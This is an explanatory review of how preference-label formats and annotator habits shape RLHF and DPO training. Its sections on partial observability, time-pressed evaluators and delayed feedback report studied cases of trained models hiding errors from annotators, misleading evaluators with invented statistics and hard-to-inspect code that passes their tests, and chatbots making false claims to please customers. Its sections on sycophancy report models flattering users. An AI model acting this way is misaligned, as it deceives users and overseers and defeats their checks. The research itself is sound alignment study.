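Response times might work better if annotators had a simpler form to fill in. MultiPref's annotators also had to state the strength of each preference, judge several categories and justify their answers, all of which took time. Stated strength had only two levels, so many comparisons had the same label and the method couldn't order them.

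The gain from agreement is harder to attribute to the new method because the standard loss received only the winner of each pair. A three-to-one vote indicates a narrower preference than a unanimous one, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on all four votes would use that information, but the main comparison doesn't include such a model. Agreement also measures how many people share a preference, which can differ from how strongly each of them holds it.

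Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies in simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk, using the simulator's rewards as the signal of preference strength. The policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Training on rankings

A ranking of five responses contains ten pairwise comparisons. A developer can train on the ten pairs separately or on the ranking as a whole, usually with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking response $y$ from the remaining set $Y$ is

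$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in Y} e^{r(y')}}$$

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) compared policies trained on pairs with policies trained on whole rankings. Five models answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked the answers. To test a trained policy, the researchers ranked the same kind of responses by the policy's average log-probability per token and calculated the correlation with the reward model's ranking. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after DPO on pairs and 0.113 after DPO on whole rankings. For two other models, the correlation was only about 0.005 higher with whole rankings than with pairs.

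Changing the loss helped more than changing the format. With the same rankings and the same small model, the best of the losses that Haldar and colleagues propose raised the correlation to 0.165. The small gain from whole rankings may be partly due to the experiment's design. Both DPO runs had the same number of training steps, and because each ranking gives ten pairs, the pairwise run may have covered fewer prompts. The rankings also came from a reward model, and the researchers removed those in which neighbouring answers were close, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can rank five long answers.

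### Picking the best of several

Asking annotators only for the best of several responses takes less effort than a full ranking. Xu, Dong and colleagues show in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) that this format can reverse the learned preference if the developer fits the answers with the formula above. That formula assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), meaning that the ratio between two responses' chances of being picked doesn't depend on which other responses are shown. The assumption fails when some responses are near-duplicates.

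Suppose 60% of annotators want a polite reply and 40% want a joking one. If they are offered one of each, 60% pick the polite reply. If they are also offered a second polite reply that makes the same points in different words, the annotators who want politeness split evenly between the two, so each polite reply gets 30% of the choices and the joking reply gets 40%. To match these shares, the reward model has to score the joking reply above both polite ones. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the joking reply over each polite one by about 18, although most annotators prefer politeness.

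Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting such answers into pairs might be more robust. In this example, whether it helps depends on what annotators reported in the first place:

| What annotators do | How the developer fits the answers | Fitted odds of a polite reply beating the joking one |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between one polite and one joking reply | As pairs | 3 to 2 |
| Pick the best of three | As one choice | 3 to 4 |
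| Pick the best of three | Winner beats each of the others | 3 to 4 |
| Rank all three | As a whole ranking | 2 to 1 |
| Rank all three | As pairs | 3 to 2 |

Suppose annotators see two polite replies and a joking one, and can pick only the best. If they pick a polite reply, they can't report that they also prefer the other polite reply to the joking one. Splitting their choice into pairs doesn't recover that comparison, but a full ranking includes it.

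Xu and colleagues also prove when the reversal happens in a population with two kinds of taste and two matching kinds of response. The reference model writes the more popular kind with probability $\zeta$, and annotators pick the best of $k$ responses drawn from it. With enough data, the policy writes only the less popular kind if the share of annotators who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{k}}{1 - \zeta^{k} - (1-\zeta)^{k}}$$

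This is the average share of popular responses in sets that contain both kinds. With $k = 2$ it is always one half, so the kind that most annotators prefer wins. With $k = 4$ and a reference model that writes the popular kind 80% of the time, it is 0.66, so a kind that 60% of annotators prefer would lose. The problem is worse when the reference model already writes mostly what people want, because votes are divided among its good responses.

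In their test on real text, they trained only reward models and used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, and it chose an informative answer about 70% of the time regardless of how many there were. With one answer of each kind, the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of choices on test pairs. With one concise and three informative answers, its accuracy on the same test fell below 50%. The theory predicts this, because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the concise one got 30%.

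Adding an option can also reverse which response the trained model favours when the preferences don't fit a single scale. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports that a policy trained by RLHF on synthetic data gave nearly all its probability to the majority's favourite of two responses. After the researchers added a third response to the dataset, the policy switched to the other of the original two. Training based on maximal lotteries, a rule from voting theory, kept the majority's favourite in both cases.

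Ordinary pairs can lead to a similar failure if the developer changes the learning rule instead. Some methods, including SLiC, use a response's plain log-probability as its score. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one idea to another, and there are 10 ways to phrase the first and 100 to phrase the second. A policy that matches the labels makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, so it expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which have more possible phrasings. DPO on pairs avoids the problem because it scores each response relative to the reference model, which already divides its probability among the phrasings.

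### When annotators see only part of what happened

All these formats assume that annotators can see what they are judging. An AI agent that installs software may take hundreds of steps, while the annotator reads only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who guesses what happened from the visible part and compares the expected value of each attempt:

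$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{visible part of first}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{visible part of second}]\big)$$

The annotator's expectations may be wrong. Their labels still fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the scores that training recovers from those labels measure only how good each attempt looks to the annotator.

Suppose an agent can hide error messages while installing a program. A failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user won't know to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. An annotator who sees no error message in the log can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. If they think a hidden failure is 20% likely, they value the silent log at −1.2 and prefer it to the log with the visible error. Training on these labels teaches the agent to hide its errors. The annotator would prefer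 the visible error only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better by making the annotator overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if a program prints nothing when it installs correctly and annotators distrust that silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read. They prove that if what annotators see depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The result applies to DPO as well as RLHF.

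Lang and colleagues confirmed the theory by computing policies in small artificial environments with a simulated annotator, without training a language model. They also gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the annotator could see and believed. This led to the best policy in three of four settings, though they attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the annotator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of labels could reveal how the annotator valued the two. Showing annotators a fuller record would supply the missing information, and a developer who can't afford to do this for every pair could do it for some.

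### Annotators short of time

Annotators who have too little time to check can also miss things that are visible to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. They trained policies on two tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the reading task, a 7B Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. In the programming task, a 7B DeepSeek model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This reward approximated the checks of evaluators in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

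New evaluators then judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
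| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. They were no less careful after the models were trained, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to inspect but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and failed the evaluator's first test.

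The time limits applied only to these final evaluations, not to the labels used in training. The task-specific reward was based on judgements from people with no time limit, and its results were no better. The experiment therefore shows that training on an imperfect reward can produce answers that mislead hurried people, but it doesn't measure the effect of giving annotators more time. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

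The models date from 2023, and results for stronger models could differ in either direction. A model that is usually right makes fewer errors for evaluators to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to find.

### Labels given after the outcome

More time with a response won't help an annotator whose judgement depends on something that hasn't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbots that advise customers. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. One chatbot falsely says that two of them do, and the customer buys one. Another admits that none does, and the customer leaves without buying. At the end of the conversation, the customer is probably happier with the first chatbot. After the television arrives, the customer prefers the second, although neither the responses nor the customer's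 wishes have changed.

The researchers propose waiting to collect feedback until the annotator knows the outcome. Real outcomes can take months and harm people, so the researchers simulate the process. A language model plays the customer, makes a purchase decision and learns whether the product meets the customer's requirement before comparing two conversations.

Their main experiments used simulated shops with three products per conversation. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and judged the conversations, producing 10,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs for each task. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with both PPO and DPO. A purchase scored −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise, its score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the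 price paid. Leaving without buying scored 0.

In the PPO experiments on Llama 2 7B, immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction, but the true score fell below zero, which means customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, given after the simulated outcome, both measures rose and the true score became positive. The same pattern appeared when Llama 3 8B recommended restaurants and courses. Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight feedback improved both outcomes and satisfaction in a study with human participants. Models trained only on the shopping task became more truthful on general benchmarks after hindsight feedback and less truthful after immediate feedback.

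Even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to mislead if it works out the consequences without relying on the chatbot's claims, because the chatbot then can't earn a better label by making false claims. The simulator's mistakes still affect the labels. In the shopping task, it could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but for career or investment advice it would have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot would learn to give whatever advice the simulator predicts will work out well.

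## Annotator habits that pass into the model

Annotators who can see everything they need may still give labels that have little to do with response quality. Random labels do limited damage. Suppose careful annotators prefer one response to another 90% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are coin flips. The recorded win rate falls to 82% and the score difference falls from 2.2 to 1.5, so training still moves the policy in the right direction, but not as far.

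A habit that annotators share is worse, because it pushes the win rates the same way on thousands of pairs. When two responses are equally good but one has a feature that annotators slightly favour, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by the factor given in the table.

| How often the favoured response wins | Score difference | Factor with beta at 1 | Factor with beta at 0.1 |
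|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 53% | 0.12 | 1.13 | 3.3 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 | 58 |

More labels make the estimate of the habit more precise but don't shrink it.

### Whether a label records a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a preference, though reward models treat every label as evidence of one. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, with examples from people who rated the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

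| Type | What the annotator does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Rates a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Rates a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
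| Measurement artefact | Misreads the response or misunderstands the task | Rates a reply that merely repeats the prompt at 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, perhaps a weakly held one | Rates a reply about leaders of insurrections at 63 and 85 | Train on it |

In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases (20%), and in 44 of those 136 the prompt and response were exactly the same. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

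These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also classify unstable ratings partly by content, calling a rating a non-attitude when the content gives no basis for a preference. Their finding that every unstable rating of generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows from their definition.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

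In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that this filtering moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. In their detailed results, though, 13.2 is the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

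More consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is a directional bias and not just noise. The pattern could also be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 cannot contradict themselves by 15 points, however little thought they give it. A developer who kept only consistent annotators might therefore be selecting the severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

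Consistency checks also miss annotators who consistently misinterpret the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check. Researchers then need to clarify the question. If the annotators instead held different values, researchers would need to decide whose values should count.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many labels are sound, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. They also accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, which is how the Bradley-Terry model would treat it. Their objection applies mainly to judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where an annotator may never have considered the question.

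Annotators may not notice when someone changes their answer. *Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 paper on choice blindness, asked 50 people to compare responses and then, four times each, presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Of the 50, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some participants justified the swapped response. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so the first label may well have reflected a real judgement. The result therefore casts more doubt on asking annotators to explain or confirm their labels afterwards than on the original labels.

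### A hypothesis about annotators under strain

An annotator's judgement may also change with their state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who work under sustained distress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Their evidence comes mostly from content moderators, who have had to view large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. They know of little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

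Their model of the effect is simple. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response by $\delta$, the recorded win rate becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the win rate without the effect. With $f$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.15, an even preference becomes 53%, which at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the validating response by 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

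Shared working conditions would also make the problem harder to detect. If annotators work in groups of $n$ whose labels have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, $N$ annotators provide only as much independent information as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

people. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators are worth about 48. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but annotators who share a bias will agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement would pass them.

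A developer who kept annotator identities and timestamps could test the hypothesis. If it is right, annotators' preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing material, and it should be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness. If labels stay stable over time after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. The cleanest test would randomly assign annotators to distressing or neutral batches, then give everyone the same pairs of responses to compare. Outsiders can only audit the tone of finished models, which is weaker evidence because a developer may have wanted a warm tone.

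### Length and formatting

Existing labels provide evidence of more familiar habits, such as annotators' preference for long responses. This preference is so well known that Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, control for length before looking for other preferences. When they don't, features that amount to length appear among those that annotators reward.

Formatting affects which response annotators prefer, even when the responses are the same length. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raise a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover diverse values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the predicted win rate by 48 percentage points.

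Those figures concern labels. The clearest evidence of how labels affect a trained policy is Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, in which training turned a small preference into an extreme one. The researchers set that preference themselves, so the experiment isolates how training changes a stylistic habit already in the data.

Length is harder to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. A student asking how to answer the professor may prefer the longer of two replies because it also covers the late penalty. The preference is a bias only to the extent that annotators would still choose the longer reply if the extra words added nothing. A developer could include a separate length term in the reward model and leave it out when training the policy, but this would also remove some of the reward longer answers get for being more complete.

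### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief. Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that annotators are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out under what conditions such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic than the model it started from.

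Take a prompt that contains a false claim. Let $p$ be the reference model's chance of agreeing with it, and let $m_A$ and $m_C$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its correcting responses. The ideal RLHF policy changes the chance of agreement by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_A - m_C)}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_A$ exceeds $m_C$. Suppose all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another, and annotators choose agreement 55% of the time. With beta at 0.1, training raises the rate of agreement with the false claim from 20% to 65% in one model and from 1% to 7% in another. The same annotator bias therefore does much less damage when the reference model already rarely agrees with the false claim.

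When beta is large, the policy becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. At smaller betas, the average rewards can predict the wrong direction. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Agreeing responses then average only 0.3. With beta at 2, $m_A$ is 1.35 and $m_C$ is 1.65, so training reduces agreement. With beta at 1, $m_A$ is 2.91 and $m_C$ is 2.72, so training increases agreement by making the charming responses more common. A developer who compared average rewards would conclude that the reward model favours corrections and would not expect this increase.

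Shapira and colleagues find experimentally that reward gaps in favour of agreement are common across models and datasets, and that these gaps predict which way behaviour shifts. They also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from rising. For a single prompt, setting the two averages equal gives a penalty of $\beta \log(m_A/m_C)$. In the 55% example this is 0.2, the same as the score difference that the annotators' lean produced. However, the developer has to know which prompts contain false claims, because the same penalty on a true claim would discourage the right answer.

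A model can be sycophantic even if its annotators didn't favor agreement. In the Olmo 3 preference pairs, for example, the sycophancy came from the models that wrote the responses.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved user ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

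The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users rate one response at a time rather than comparing two, but the same logic applies. OpenAI believes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Unlike a hired annotator, someone who rates a reply to their own message is also judging whether they were right.

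In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Liang and colleagues found something similar with simulated shoppers, whose immediate ratings rewarded a chatbot that misled them.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because the users liked it. A trial that measures approval was unlikely to catch the fault, because the new training signal also rewarded approval.

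The episode is weaker evidence about user ratings than people often assume. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes.

### Familiar text and the loss of variety

Models often repeat nearly the same answer, even to a request as open as "tell me a joke about coffee". Researchers call this mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to annotators. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour conventional text even when it is no better.

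To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each response was by the average log-probability per token that a pretrained model gave it, then estimated the weight $\alpha$ in

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

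The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Annotators had 1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds of finding a response more helpful when it was one standard deviation more typical than the alternative.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, grammatical and well-organised text is also more probable under a language model, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect good writing rather than bias.

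Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the trained model raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above one, which makes common responses even more common. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the reference model favoured one of two equally good one-word answers by 3 to 2, the trained model would give that answer 94% of the time.

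For longer responses, that figure is far too high. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token. For responses of equal length, adapting their estimate to the formula means dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tokens. The power is then about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Familiarity still matters, since at a beta of 0.1 an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by at least 33. But the distribution narrows sharply only for very short answers.

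Evidence from trained models is mixed on how training affects the variety of their output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) disputes that all models lose variety. In some model families the largest drop comes during supervised fine-tuning, and some models are more varied than the human data they should match.

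Annotators also aren't the only possible cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. None of this work compares policies trained on the same pairs with and without the familiarity bias, which would show how much the bias contributes. The bias would also work against the spread of probability that Won and colleagues expect from instruction-following data.

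Much of the variety survives in the trained model and comes back with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask for five responses together with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. *Verbalized Sampling* gives these average diversity scores, where 100 would mean that the responses have nothing in common:

| | One response at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
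|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list produces more than half of the gain in each case, and nearly all of it for jokes. A model that writes five jokes in a row can avoid repeating the earlier ones, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the stated probabilities recover what the model learned in pretraining.

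### Reading a dataset before training on it

Developers usually discover annotators' habits from the model's behaviour after training, but they could instead look for them in the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that would explain a set of labels, then checks how well an AI annotator following those principles reproduces the labels.

Movva and colleagues use a method that doesn't depend on a language model guessing the right principles. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses such lists as combinations of a few recurring features, then finds 32 ways in which the responses in a dataset tend to differ, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words. Finally, they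 fit

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + c\,\ell)$$

where $z$ is how much more strongly the first response shows the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $b$ measures how much annotators reward the feature.

The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer formality. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. As a result, PRISM's pairs differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, and Community Alignment's pairs differ in content, such as whether an answer discusses the environment. A developer can use the method to find out what a dataset can measure before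 paying for any labels.

What annotators reward also varies between datasets. The changes in win rate below hold length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
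| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps instead of abstract advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (the SHP dataset) | Informal language or slang | +7 |

A developer who pools HH-RLHF and LMArena data trains a model on the judgments of one group of people who rate responses lower for complying with harmful requests and another group who rate them lower for refusing.

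The sustainability result shows how a model can learn the wrong lesson from preference labels. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The annotators were rejecting the digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. Similarly, HH-RLHF's annotators may have wanted direct answers where they were possible, and a model trained on their labels may learn never to admit doubt.

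The analysis also identifies which pairs reflect a habit, so a developer can change them. On LMArena, the refusal feature picked out pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Movva and colleagues trained one small reward model on the original votes and another after reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error.

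They didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards, so the effect on a model's behaviour is still unknown. Reversing labels is also a stronger step than deleting them. It replaces the users' judgement with the developer's, and if some of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, it would train the reward model to score those higher too.

Movva and colleagues' features achieve about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, and reveal over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They excluded questions with objectively right answers because the numbers they start from contain little information about correctness. The method is also unlikely to reveal the kind of trait that Aden-Ali and colleagues spread thinly across thousands of ordinary-looking pairs, since no single pair shows it.

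### AI judges as annotators

An AI judge doesn't get tired, upset or rushed, and it has no stake in whether the user was right. Developers can also have it label every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, to see whether the order affects its choice. They rarely have the money to run this check on human annotators.

Stable ratings can still be meaningless, though. An AI judge that always picks its most likely answer will give "Hello" the same rating every time and so pass a repeat test. A better test is to reword the item or swap the order, as Bansal and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

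AI judges also share some human habits. Zhang and colleagues checked how often a pretrained model gives the higher probability to the response that annotators chose. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, five pretrained models did so for 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs. On a set of summaries that people had compared, the range was 51.6% to 56.4%. The tasks differ and the test doesn't hold quality constant, so it can't establish that GPT-4 is more drawn to familiar text than people are. But the results don't suggest that replacing people with an AI judge removes the preference for familiar text. Sycophancy still rose after training on the AI-judged part of the Olmo 3 data, so using an AI judge doesn't remove that habit either.

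One bias is peculiar to AI judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that they favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias is larger for smaller students and for subjective questions, and it is hard to detect. The paper studies judges that evaluate finished models, but a judge that labels training pairs could show the same bias when one of the two responses comes from a related model. Training would then make the policy more like the judge's own family of models. If the developer also used a related judge to evaluate the result, the same bias would raise its score.

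The separate quirks of a thousand people partly cancel out, but labels from a single AI judge all share the same ones. In the formula for shared working conditions, a thousand such labels count as a single annotator, because $\rho$ is 1 and they all belong to one group. Using judges from several unrelated model families would dilute each judge's bias toward output from related models and its other individual quirks, but not a shared bias toward long or familiar text.

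## Pooling labels from people who disagree

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. One may prefer formal replies and another friendly ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard training, in which the developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Because that model gives each response a single score, fitting it resolves the disagreement by some rule, even if the developer hasn't considered which one.

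### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the rule is *Borda count*, after a voting method of that name. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the dataset. If $D(y')$ is the share of response $y'$ in the pool, then

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\, P(y \text{ beats } y')$$

where $P$ is the win rate across all annotators, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally common. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to any pool from which the developer draws both responses independently. Both proofs assume unlimited labels and a model that can give every response any score.

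The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, so

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$ and has the same form for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. A then beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. In the table, A and B are equally common, and only C's share of the pool varies.

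| Share of C | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.260 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.320 | 38% |

A ranks first when C makes up less than 20% of the pool, and B ranks first when C makes up more. With DPO's beta at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 8 when C's share is 10%, and the odds of B over A by about 115 when C's share is 40%. More labels don't help, because these figures are already calculated for an unlimited number of labels.

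B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of annotators rank A last. But whether B wins depends on how often some model happened to write C. That frequency matters because the pooled preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even though each annotator is perfectly consistent. Shirali and colleagues show that pooling causes a misfit even if each annotator follows their own Bradley-Terry model.

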